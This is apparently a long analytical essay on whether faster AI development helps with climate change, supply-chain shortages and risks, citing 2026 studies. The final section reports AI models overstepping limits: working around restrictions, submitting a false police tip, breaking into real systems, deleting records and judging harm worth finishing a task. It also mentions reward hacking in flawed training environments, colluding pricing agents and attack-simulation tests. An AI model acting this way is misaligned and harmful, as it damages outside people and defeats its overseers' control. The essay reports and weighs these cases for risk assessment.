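So far the emissions have come from particular buildings and oil fields. AI may have a larger effect by making the whole economy grow, since richer people tend to travel more, build more and buy more. Estimating this requires an integrated assessment model, which joins a simple model of the economy to a simple model of the climate. The best known is DICE, the model by William Nordhaus (Ted's uncle) mentioned earlier. It works in a loop:

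1. People use labour, machines and buildings to produce goods.
2. Production emits greenhouse gases, unless somebody pays to reduce them.
3. The gases warm the planet.
4. Warming destroys part of what people produce.
5. People consume some of the rest and invest some in new machines, and the loop starts again.

In DICE, the share of output lost grows with the square of the temperature rise. The world loses 3.12% of its output each year at 3°C of warming and 6.1% at 4.2°C. An imaginary planner looks for the path of investment and emissions cuts that gives people the most welfare over time.

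The model also yields the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In principle, a researcher calculates it by running the model with and without an extra tonne of emissions and measuring how much consumption people lose. With weak climate policy and no special treatment of AI, the social cost of carbon for 2025 is $84 a tonne, so v in the inequality, the value of avoiding one GtCO2e, is $84 billion.

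Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to the latest version of DICE. In their model, DICE-AI, AI affects the economy and the climate in five ways:

- Computing. Data centres and other AI equipment cause more emissions per dollar of investment than ordinary equipment does. The starting level is 220 million tonnes a year, including emissions from construction.
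- Applications. AI reduces emissions throughout the economy at no extra cost. Ye and colleagues set this saving at 3 GtCO2e in 2035, midway between the Stern and IEA estimates.
- Adaptation. Better forecasts and warnings, for example, reduce the damage that a given amount of warming does. At most, AI cuts the loss at 3°C from 3.12% of output to 1.81%, and the world gets half of that benefit by 2050.
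- Productivity. AI speeds up research, so the same workers and machines produce more, although new ideas gradually become harder to find.
- Automation. Machines take over more tasks from workers, which makes it worthwhile to build more machines.

The first two enter a short formula for emissions before any deliberate climate policy:

E = (1 − Ω) × (σ × K + σ_AI × K_AI)

K is the value of ordinary machines and buildings, and K_AI is the value of AI equipment. Each σ is the emissions per dollar of the corresponding capital. Ω is the fraction of emissions that AI applications remove.

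Suppose ordinary equipment emits 40 Gt a year, AI equipment emits 1 Gt, and AI applications cut the total by 5%. Emissions are then 0.95 × 41, or about 39 Gt, which is 1 Gt less than without AI. But if AI also makes the economy grow until it has 10% more ordinary equipment, emissions rise to 0.95 × 45, or nearly 43 Gt, which is more than without AI. This is another rebound effect, caused here by economic growth.

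Nobody knows how much AI will add to growth, so Ye and colleagues modelled two scenarios. In the first, AI resembles earlier information and communications technology (ICT), such as personal computers and the internet, and growth in output per person settles at about 2.1% a year. In the second, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% in 2100. Without AI's extra contribution, growth slows to 1.8%.

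### A warmer but richer world

The table shows the results. Except in the last two rows, climate policy is weak, with an average carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year.

| | DICE without added AI | ICT-like AI | AI as an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2100 (GtCO2) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Gain from AI, as a permanent rise in consumption | | 7.62% | 87.18% |
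| Climate cost of AI, as a permanent fall in consumption | | 1.59% | 23.24% |
| Share of the gain that the climate cost offsets | | 20.82% | 26.66% |
| The same share with an optimal carbon tax | | 3.64% | 1.14% |
| The same share if policy limits warming to 2°C | | 10.60% | 2.98% |

For a family that would otherwise consume $10,000 of goods a year, ICT-like AI is worth an extra $762 a year. The additional warming reduces that gain by $159, to $603.

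AI adds 0.1°C of warming in the future with ICT-like AI and 0.8°C in the industrial-revolution future, which counts against recommending it as a remedy for climate change. Judging by the other figures, AI applications cut emissions by about a tenth in 2100 in both futures, but growth and computing add more than that. With ICT-like AI, growth adds 12.8 Gt a year by 2100 and computing adds 9.9 Gt. In the industrial-revolution future, growth adds 21.2 Gt and computing adds 40.4 Gt.

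To reverse this, applications would have to cut the whole economy's carbon intensity (its emissions per dollar of output) by about 28% in the first future and 90% in the second. In 2050, the first cut would be like taking the world from Cambodia's present carbon intensity to Greece's, and the second like taking it from Pakistan's to Sweden's. Sweden, which has an effective carbon tax, took four years to make a cut like the first and 26 years to make one like the second.

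However, the gains from AI are four to five times the climate cost, even with weak policy. In the main results, AI leaves people better off, though the title *AI worsens climate change*, while accurate, might suggest otherwise. The gains come almost entirely from economic growth, so anyone using the model to defend AI would have to argue that AI makes people rich enough to bear a warmer climate. Schmidt and Huang make a quite different argument.

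Adaptation could more than offset the damage from this extra warming. In DICE, 3.4°C of warming reduces output by about 4.0%. With ICT-like AI, warming reaches 3.5°C and the loss would be 4.2%, but it falls to about 3.4% if adaptation has delivered half of its maximum benefit. Adaptation also lowers the social cost of carbon in 2025 from $84 to $61. So premise 2, that AI can substantially reduce the harm, could be true even if AI raises emissions. But this depends heavily on how well adaptation works, which Ye and colleagues had to infer from studies of separate sectors.

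In the industrial-revolution future, the social cost of carbon instead rises to $105 in 2025 and more than $4,000 in 2100. DICE treats damage as a share of output, so a much richer world loses far more money from the same warming, and this world is also hotter.

### Carbon taxes help AI investors too

An optimal carbon tax equals the social cost of carbon, so people cut emissions whenever doing so costs less than the damage it prevents. With ICT-like AI, this tax would be $53 a tonne in 2025 and $105 in 2050. It would reduce the climate cost of AI from about 20% of the gains to less than 4%.

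In the model, such a tax increases investment in AI, even though AI equipment causes a lot of emissions. With weak climate policy, the planner puts 3.3% of output into ICT-like AI in 2100, compared with 3.7% if policy limits warming to 2°C. In the industrial-revolution future, the share rises from 5.1% to 12.7%. Warming damages the economy in which AI would earn its return, so preventing warming makes AI a better investment.

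This weakens Schmidt's framing of the issue as a choice between betting on AI and constraining it. A planner who cared only about getting the most from AI would still want a carbon tax. But the planner looks decades ahead and counts everyone's losses. A company that has to pay the tax next year, while most of the benefit goes to other people, may reasonably oppose it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

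The finding that AI does more good than harm depends on how much damage warming is assumed to cause. Ye and colleagues tried two other published damage estimates. With the milder one, climate costs offset only about 5% of the gains from ICT-like AI. With the harsher one, and still with weak policy, they offset 106%, so the world would be slightly better off without AI's extra growth and emissions. An optimal carbon tax lowers that 106% to 8%. People who think DICE understates climate damage, as many of its critics do, therefore have reason to insist on a carbon tax before accepting AI's extra growth.

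The computing figures look too high. In the industrial-revolution future, computing adds 40.4 Gt of emissions in 2100, which is more than two-thirds of current world emissions and over 100 times what the IEA expects from data centres in 2035. The model has no separate energy sector, so it can't represent a data centre replacing its gas turbines with solar panels and batteries. Emissions per dollar of AI equipment fall over time, but more slowly than the amount of equipment grows. If data centres ran entirely on clean power by 2100 and applications still removed a tenth of other emissions, AI would still add about 5 Gt in the first future and 13 Gt in the second, instead of 14 and 49.

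Ye and colleagues may also understate what AI could invent. In their model, AI applications reduce emissions, but AI doesn't make deliberate emissions cuts cheaper. A catalyst that halved the price of clean fuel would count only if one raised Ω to allow for it. Advocates of faster development can fairly say that this leaves out what they hope for most, and that a few large inventions could achieve a 28% cut by the end of the century. A 90% cut is much harder to imagine without strong climate policy.

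The model also has a single representative household, so the gains and losses fall on the same people. In reality, an investor in California might gain while a farmer in Bangladesh loses, and the total could rise even if the farmer received none of the gain.

The model also omits accidents and misuse, so its planner can invest in AI as fast as is profitable without risking catastrophe. A net gain in DICE-AI therefore can't establish premise 4, that the benefits of speed exceed its dangers, though it does suggest that growth may be a bigger benefit than any reduction in emissions.

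### Why the IEA expects so little extra energy demand

The IEA also found that AI-driven growth would raise the world's energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which sounds like a much smaller effect.

Much of the contrast comes from the dates, because an effect that is small in 2035 can be large by the end of the century. If AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, raising it from roughly 1.8% to 2.1%, the economy is only 3% larger than it would otherwise be after ten years, but 25% larger after 75. MIT Sloan reports that in En-ROADS, another model of the economy and climate, a 25% larger world economy raises expected warming in 2100 from 3.3°C to 3.6°C.

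The IEA also expects AI to help mainly knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, where extra output needs little extra energy. A law firm that uses AI to handle twice as many contracts doesn't need a second office, whereas a cement works that doubles its output burns about twice as much fuel. DICE-AI instead gives all ordinary equipment in a given year the same emissions per dollar. It also assumes that automation greatly increases the number of machines in the economy. The IEA's approach seems better for the next ten years. Later, AI may run robots in factories and on building sites, which would bring DICE-AI's assumption about machines closer to the truth.

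Energy demand could rise by 4% without raising emissions if solar and nuclear plants supplied all the additional energy. The IEA expects energy policy and technology to affect demand much more than AI-driven growth will. In DICE-AI's most alarming results, climate policy stays weak for the whole century. With policy that weak, the model projects 3.4°C of warming even without the added AI, compared with the 2.8°C that UNEP expects from current policies.

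The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of final energy consumption by 2035, so even its small percentages for data-centre growth matter. Growth that adds 1% would cancel a third of that saving, and 4% would more than cancel it.

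## Supply chains in 2026: AI as a remedy for shortages and as a cause of them

Advocates of faster AI development argue that it would help relieve shortages as well as global warming, and several supply problems in 2026 can be used to test that claim. War in the Middle East cut off much of the Gulf's oil and gas from March. A typhoon closed container terminals in Shanghai and Ningbo for about three days in August. Carmakers and makers of medical devices have had trouble buying memory chips, mainly because AI data centres take so many of them.

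### How a small shock grows

Supply chains are fragile partly because many goods come from very few companies. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers, phones and cars. A carmaker that loses one of these suppliers can turn to the other two, but they may have no DRAM left to sell.

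Companies save money by having parts arrive just before they need them, but this adds to the danger because they have little spare stock when deliveries are late. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, simulated a supply chain in which most companies hold about one day's spare stock. A three-day port closure raised its costs by 19%. The closure raised costs by only 2.5% in a chain with much more stock, but that chain cost more than twice as much to run even when the port stayed open.

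Some dependencies are hard to see. About half of the sulphur shipped by sea passes through the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. Refineries turn sulphur into acid to process copper, and every electrical transformer contains copper. A German transformer factory with no supplier near the Gulf may still run short of copper because of a war there.

Companies can also enlarge a shock by reacting to it. In the bullwhip effect, small changes in demand grow as orders pass from the shop to the factory. Suppose customers buy 100 crates of beer a week, and each company in the chain wants a stock equal to the latest week's orders. Sales then rise to 110 crates a week and stay there. The retailer orders 120 crates, 110 to replace what it sold and 10 to enlarge its stock. The wholesaler then orders 140, 120 to replace what the retailer bought and 20 to enlarge its own stock. In general,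 each company orders 2D − P crates, where D is the number its customers order this week and P is the number they ordered last week.

| Crates | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Retailer orders | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 180 | 60 |
| Factory makes | 100 | 260 | 0 |

When customers wanted 10% more beer, the factory made 160% more and then stopped its machines, even though every company followed a rule that looked sensible and goods arrived without delay.

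Delays make swings in orders worse, because people order again when the first order hasn't arrived. John Sterman found in a 1989 experiment that players did not fully account for goods already on their way. Other researchers later traced the swings to four other causes: forecasts that rely too heavily on recent sales, orders in large batches, inflated orders when a supplier rations goods, and changing prices. But when Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue ran an experiment without any of these four causes, the swings remained.

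Researchers measure the bullwhip effect by dividing the variance of a company's orders by the variance of customer demand. Joo and colleagues simulated a supply chain with an ordering rule based on how Sterman's players ordered. The ratio rose at every step, from 0.75 for the retailer's orders to 1.32 for the wholesaler's, 2.48 for the importer's and 3.76 for the factory's.

### A typhoon, a strait and more coal

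The climate can disrupt supply through storms. Joo and colleagues matched 240 typhoons and other tropical cyclones from 2019 to 2025 with satellite records of ships at 136 ports. When a storm passed within 400 km of a port, traffic fell sharply in 46% of cases, and in a typical disruption the port lost the equivalent of 1.8 days of normal traffic. In August 2026, Typhoon Dolphin worsened congestion at Chinese ports. That congestion stranded the equivalent of 2.4 million standard containers, according to a trade-press headline that Joo and colleagues cite. Climatologists expect warmer oceans to make the strongest storms stronger, though nobody can blame a single typhoon on climate change.

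Supply shocks can also add to warming. According to a summary of IEA findings on the website AskFuzz, the war in the Gulf made gas expensive, and Asia's gas demand fell by about 1% in the first half of 2026, partly because power companies switched to coal. Coal emits roughly twice as much carbon dioxide as gas per unit of electricity. If Asia normally burns about 450 billion cubic metres of gas in half a year and coal replaced all of the lost 1%, emissions would rise by around 10 million tonnes, or 0.02% of the world's annual total.

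So the two crises do worsen each other, as premise 1 says, but in this case the effect on the climate is tiny. It would be larger if governments responded to the war by building coal plants that run for decades. Food is a more immediate worry, because more than 30% of the world's trade in urea, a common fertiliser, normally passes through Hormuz. Losing that fertiliser would be especially hard on farmers who have already lost part of a harvest to drought.

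### What AI tools do for supply chains

AI could most obviously help by revealing hidden dependencies. A language model can read company reports, news and customs records and pick out statements such as "this firm buys resin from that one". Software can then combine these statements into a map that shows, for example, which products depend on one port. *The Strait of Hormuz Wake-Up Call*, from the think tank TRENDS, proposes using such maps to find suppliers that are exposed and partners that have spare capacity. The maps can only be as complete as the public records they draw on.

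Other tools forecast demand and disruption, set stock levels or choose new routes for goods. Amazon uses AI to predict what customers will want and where, so it can place stock near them. In Singapore, Amazon's cloud business and a public research centre built an agent that collects information from several company databases and helps staff change orders. *From prediction to action* (Seth, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that the agent removes up to 50% of the manual work of looking up and reconciling records.

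Saving office work is useful, but it is a poor measure of whether goods arrive. The "up to 50%" figure is the vendor's best case, with no comparison group. Daws (2026), in *Supply chains detect fast, act slow*, puts the cost of supply-chain disruption to businesses at about $184 billion in 2025 and complains that companies still spend mostly on faster detection when they need faster action. If he is right, better predictions alone won't help much, just as a good contrail forecast did little when dispatchers didn't use it.

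### Language models in the beer game

Some researchers now let AI agents place orders. They usually test these agents in the beer game, a classroom simulation in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order. Players pay for unsold stock and late deliveries, they can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees how much customers order.

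In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave language models all four roles in the 25-week game. They ran it 30 times for each model and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students in 12 university classes. GPT-4o mini, an older model, had about twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower. With a spending limit and shared information about customer demand, the best reduction was 80%.

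The winner is a small model that anyone can download and run on a good laptop. It beat GPT-5 mini by a wide margin, so a larger or more famous model is not necessarily better at ordering stock.

The agents were less reliable than their averages suggest. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644, well above the students' average of roughly 5,900 to 6,900, calculated from the published percentages. Long and colleagues call the underlying problem "agent bullwhip", in which small differences between an agent's decisions from one run to the next grow as they pass up the chain. These differences appeared even when customers bought the same amount every week. Asking Qwen-3 4B for each order 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help. The team concluded that the model had no stable ordering policy that repeated sampling could uncover.

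Specialised training did help. The team had the model play many simulated games and adjusted it to favour decisions that led to lower costs than in the other games. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and its worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. However, this method used one shared model that learned from all four companies' results. Training a separate model for each company on only that company's costs did not produce the same coordination. This is a serious limit because real companies seldom share their costs with suppliers.

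A spending limit is much easier to introduce. It cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25% without any training, because an agent that had run out of stock could no longer place an enormous order. The more advanced models did worse when they received five weeks of demand history and an analysis of it than when they saw only the current week's customer demand.

Students are a weak comparison anyway, because many companies already order stock with a formula. Joo and colleagues included such a formula in their version of the game. Their chain runs from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11, all four receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, the estimate changes to 70% or 30%. In half of the cases, the port then closes from day 17 to day 19.

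Under the formula, each company tops up its stock to a fixed level. After a warning, the importer raises that level by the expected shortage, which is the probability of a closure times its length times daily demand. On day 11 this gives 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units. The team compared the formula with four recent language models on ten patterns of customer demand.

| Who places the orders | Cost with no warning and the port open | Extra units ordered if the warning rises to 70% | Change in expected cost due to the warnings |
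|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 593 | 14.0 | −2 |
| Rule imitating human players | 1,284 | 8.6 | −6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | +169 |

In normal weather, all four language models did better than the simulated human players but worse than a formula simple enough for a spreadsheet. After the warnings, three of the four models ordered far more than the formula did. The warnings raised costs for both Claude models on all ten demand patterns, by about 7% for Opus and 16% for Sonnet. The smaller increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance.

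The Sonnet chain lost the most because its agents ordered at the wrong time and from the wrong place. Only goods that the importer ordered on day 11 or 12 could get through before the port closed, but the Sonnet agents placed most of their extra orders later. In the case where the warning rose to 70% and the port closed, the wholesaler also drew stock away from the importer, and the importer's unfilled orders tripled.

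The test used only ten demand patterns and set the models' reasoning effort to low. The same models might do better with more reasoning. But the formula needs no reasoning, and the warnings could help it only slightly. In 1,000 simulated demand patterns, its best version, which added half of the expected shortage, reduced costs by about 1%.

### When every company reacts together

Joo and colleagues also let all four companies use the formula's typhoon buffer, instead of only the importer, and costs rose by nearly 10%. Using the buffer looks reasonable for each company on its own, but when all four do it, they empty the warehouse that most needs stock before the port closes.

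The same thing could happen on a larger scale if thousands of companies used the same few models. Suppose 100 companies each order 100 units a week on average, and each one's orders typically vary by 10 units. If they vary independently, most of the errors cancel, and total orders vary by about 1%. If every company makes the same error at the same time, the total varies by 10%. In symbols, the standard deviation of the total is

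σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where n is the number of companies, σ is the standard deviation of one company's orders, and ρ is the correlation between any two companies. With a correlation of only 0.1, total orders already vary by 3.3%, more than three times as much as when companies act independently.

Companies that share a model can still place different orders. Long and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same model. These differences would largely cancel across many companies, but a shared bias would not. The Claude chains in the typhoon game lost money on every demand pattern because their errors tended to go in the same direction. Joo and colleagues never mixed models within a chain, so their results don't show how much mixing them would have helped.

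The bias could also be towards underestimating risk. Joo and colleagues mention a test in which language models read hurricane forecasts for ports and often set the alert too low. Companies that relied on those models would run short of stock at the same time. In a simulation of a drug supply chain, early alerts led AI buyers to more than double their stockpiling, while total supply stayed about the same. Companies that use the same model may also share a provider, so one outage could stop them all from planning. The IEA notes that attackers have already targeted data centres in conflict zones.

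AI agents that set prices could also collude. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a test of AI agents in a disrupted supply chain, cites experiments in which pricing agents learned to do so. If this happened during a shortage, customers would pay more even if no manager had agreed to fix prices.

People herd too. Occhino (2026), in *The Iran war has companies stockpiling like the Pentagon*, cites a survey in which 81% of businesses were stockpiling or about to start. The Swiss packaging maker SIG added €80 million of inventory in half a year. An AI model is at least easier to test and correct than a frightened manager. A company can test it on a thousand false alarms before letting it buy anything, and a developer who finds a bias can correct it for every customer at once. A cautious company might use a language model to estimate the chance of a closure from the news, but set the size of the order with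 a formula that has a spending limit.

### What helped in the energy crisis

The war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February is a much harder test than a game. Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas passed in 2025. New Energy World, citing the IEA, reports that oil shipments through the strait fell from 20 million barrels a day to about 3.8 million in early April. Even after exporters sent more oil through pipelines, global oil exports were still down by over 13 million barrels a day.

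Oil stocks filled part of the gap. The IEA's 32 member countries, which must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports, agreed on 11 March to release 400 million barrels, according to the agency's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*. That would cover a loss of 13 million barrels a day for about a month. Schuler (2026) reports in *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On* that the member countries agreed in October to speed up the release of about 100 million barrels, including more than 20 million of diesel.

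Spare capacity helped as well. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had pipelines that bypass the strait, and by October other export routes and ship-to-ship transfers had helped bring the Gulf's crude exports back to more than 80% of their pre-war level. Gas had no other route out, so producers elsewhere replaced most of it, and customers in Europe and Asia went without the rest. Diplomacy also helped lower prices through a ceasefire, but fighting resumed and prices rose again.

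By November these buffers were running low. Hürriyet Daily News' *Mideast crisis ‘largest threat’ to energy security ever* quotes the IEA's warning that it was increasingly up to "consumers — and high prices — to absorb the impact".

AI's role is harder to establish. MGN, summarising an analysis by a shipping website, says that companies relied on AI for planning and routing more than in any previous crisis, but gives no measurements. It also says the feared closure of the strait never fully happened, whereas the IEA describes traffic through it as essentially halted. McDaniel (2026), in *Operational Antifragility in Action*, writes that many supply-chain managers fell back on their COVID-19 plans.

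Routing software can only choose among routes that exist. Euronews (2026) contrasts Hormuz with the Red Sea, where ships could avoid danger by taking another route, an option that tankers inside the Gulf don't have. Companies could move some consumer goods overland, and Bloomberg's *Iran War Diversifies Gulf Trade to Inland Routes* (2026) describes new inland transport across the region. AI may well have helped plan those journeys, but lorries can't replace a fleet of gas tankers.

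AI can help one company in a shortage without helping the world. Suppose two factories need the last available shipment of sulphur, and one has an AI system that finds it an hour earlier. That factory stays open and the other closes. The first factory's owner can truthfully report that AI prevented a shutdown, but there is no more sulphur than before. The world gains only if AI finds supplies that nobody would have used, or sends supplies to where people need them most.

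AI could have done more before the war, by reducing how much oil people burn. If the 3% energy saving that the IEA thinks AI could deliver by 2035 had applied to oil in 2026, it would have saved about 3 million barrels a day, nearly a quarter of April's loss. Drivers, shipping lines and factories would have had to adopt existing tools years ago.

### The shortages that AI causes

Meanwhile, AI has caused a serious memory shortage. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of DRAM. The IEA expects this memory to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. Memory makers have shifted production towards it, which leaves less capacity for the ordinary memory in phones and cars. CSIS reports that data centres will probably use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. OpenAI alone reportedly secured agreements in 2025 for up to 40% of all DRAM.

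In June 2026, American trade associations for carmakers, medical device makers, retailers and others asked the Trump administration to act. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%. The average price must therefore have risen to about four and a half times its earlier level.

IDC (2026), a market research firm, calls AI the main cause of the memory chip shortage but adds that the big producers are deliberately holding back expansion to protect their profits. They have some reason for caution, because a new factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes years to build, and demand may have fallen by the time it opens. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that one industry executive doesn't expect supply and demand to balance before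 late 2028.

Buyers are making the shortage worse. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes hoarding by everyone from street traders to major manufacturers. This is a real case of the bullwhip effect. A phone maker that expects to receive half of what it orders may order twice as much, and the chipmaker can't tell how much of that demand is genuine. When the new factories open, buyers may cancel orders at the same time, as in week 2 of the beer example.

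Data centres also compete with other users for electrical equipment. Gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, leaving manufacturers with a backlog, so a utility replacing an old coal plant with a gas plant may have to wait. AI servers also strain the supply of transformers and power electronics because they draw so much power in a small space. The IEA expects a refrigerator-sized server rack in 2027 to draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Some of this equipment depends on critical minerals from very few producers, notably in China, and recent trade restrictions have targeted these minerals.

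Wind farms and car chargers need transformers too. If data centres buy them first, AI will delay some of the clean energy that its advocates expect it to speed up. High prices should eventually lead manufacturers to build more factories, and by 2030 memory and transformers might be cheaper than if AI had never boomed, but that would be too late for a hospital that needs a new scanner in 2027.

### How much stronger models would help

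Most of the benefits for supply chains don't depend on faster frontier development. In the typhoon game, a formula set stock levels better than the recent language models did, and companies had routing software long before chatbots. Specialised tools already forecast storms well. Mapping suppliers needs a model that can read, but today's models read well enough. The harder problem is that many suppliers keep their customers secret.

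The beer game results provide one real argument for progress in AI models. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and Long and colleagues consider the choice of model more important than anything else they tried. Progress on larger models also helped the small Qwen model, which Alibaba trained partly on their output. But once a model of that size had learned to reason, specialised training cut its costs by another 40%. A company that wants lower costs next year would probably do better to train a small model than to wait for a larger one.

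Stronger models might help more with engineering. If a carmaker can't get one memory chip, an AI system could redesign the circuit board around another, rewrite the software and prepare the safety tests. That would relieve the shortage instead of moving it to another buyer, provided the substitute isn't scarce too. Research on materials that need fewer critical minerals could help in the same way, although these materials would take a long time to get from laboratory to factory, as described earlier.

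The benefit of faster development has to be weighed against the shortages it causes. Disruptions cost businesses $184 billion in 2025. If stronger models would prevent an extra 5% of such losses each year, getting them two years sooner would save about $18 billion. Quarterly DRAM revenue, meanwhile, has risen by about $157 billion over the past year. If buyers other than data centres paid 30% of that increase, roughly their share of memory output, the shortage cost them about $47 billion in three months.

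That comparison somewhat overstates the case against AI. Most of the $47 billion went to chipmakers, so the world as a whole lost much less than the buyers did. Data centres also use memory to run existing models, so wider use of AI would strain supply even if nobody trained a stronger one. Still, a modest slowdown in the build-out could help other buyers a lot. If data centres took 10% less memory and factories could switch production freely, other buyers would have 37% of the world's output instead of 30%, nearly a quarter more. Switching takes time, and some long-term contracts would hinder it, but it should be quicker than building a new factory.

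## Accidents and misuse in 2026: how the risks grow with capability

The memory shortage is a side effect of AI working as intended, whereas Premise 4 is about accidents and misuse. The evidence on both is much better than when Schmidt made his bet in 2024, because AI companies and a British government institute have since published detailed accounts of what went wrong in their own tests.

### A false tip to the police

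On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form there to indicate that it might have information about a case. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

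Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around limits on the tool it used to read web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but it doesn't name the organisations, so outsiders can't easily check this claim.

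Anthropic calls the common pattern "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

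### Break-ins during security tests

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four worse accidents, in which its models broke into real computer systems. In each case, a testing partner had set the model an exercise to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. As is normal in such exercises, the models ran without the safeguards that usually block hacking.

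Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. The fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

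The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience in its own tests of Mythos 5, in which it deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic first said that its models had attacked real systems because the models mistook them for part of a simulation. It withdrew this explanation after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record with different evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic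 concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it was willing to risk harm to finish its task.

### Do better models have more accidents?

The accidents don't show that a more capable model is always more likely to misbehave. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

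But the expected harm from accidents depends on more than this rate. It is roughly

n × r × d

where n is the number of tasks that people give to AI, r is the share of tasks in which the model does something harmful, and d is the average damage when it does. If r falls from 80% to 30%, expected harm still rises if n × d grows more than 2.7 times. More capable models tend to increase both. People trust them with more work, and a model that can break into a database can do more damage than one that can only fill in a form. Training can therefore make AI safer while it becomes more capable, but it has to do so again with every generation.

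The 80% and 30% rates come from a situation designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. The newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

There is more direct evidence that haste causes accidents. AI companies train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If a task is badly built, the model can earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by that spring the company was producing practice tasks faster than its systems could check them. In April the company froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, and flagged problems in more than 10% of the training environments.

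To find out whether such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In later simulations, this model tended to break out of its confinement and attack other simulated systems. The same model without the flawed training did not go nearly as far. Anthropic suspects that faults it had failed to remove contributed to the summer's incidents. This is only a hypothesis, though an awkward one for a company to publish, and it supports the claim that the pace of development adds to the danger separately from capability.

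### The same skills help an engineer and an attacker

Suppose an electricity company asks an AI agent why a substation keeps shutting down. The agent has to read months of records, form a hypothesis, write a program to test it, and try another hypothesis if the first fails. Someone who wanted to black out a town would need an agent with the same abilities.

For example, the ability to work on long tasks makes a model both more useful and more dangerous. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A model that lost track of its task after 20 minutes could not have done that much damage, but it also couldn't search overnight for a better catalyst. Persistence has the same effect. Chemists want a model that keeps trying after repeated failures, as long as it doesn't try to break into a database it has been locked out of.

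This overlap matters most for the benefits that depend on frontier AI. The strongest argument for more capable models was that they could do research, which requires planning, programming and using tools. Specialised tools offer a better balance of benefit and risk. The hurricane model, for example, helps warn cities about storms and can't be used to break into their computers.

### Breaking into a simulated company for $168

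The AI Security Institute measures how well models could help an attacker by having them attack simulated networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these tests, an attack on a small and weakly defended company. The institute then built harder tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates a company's network rather than a power grid.

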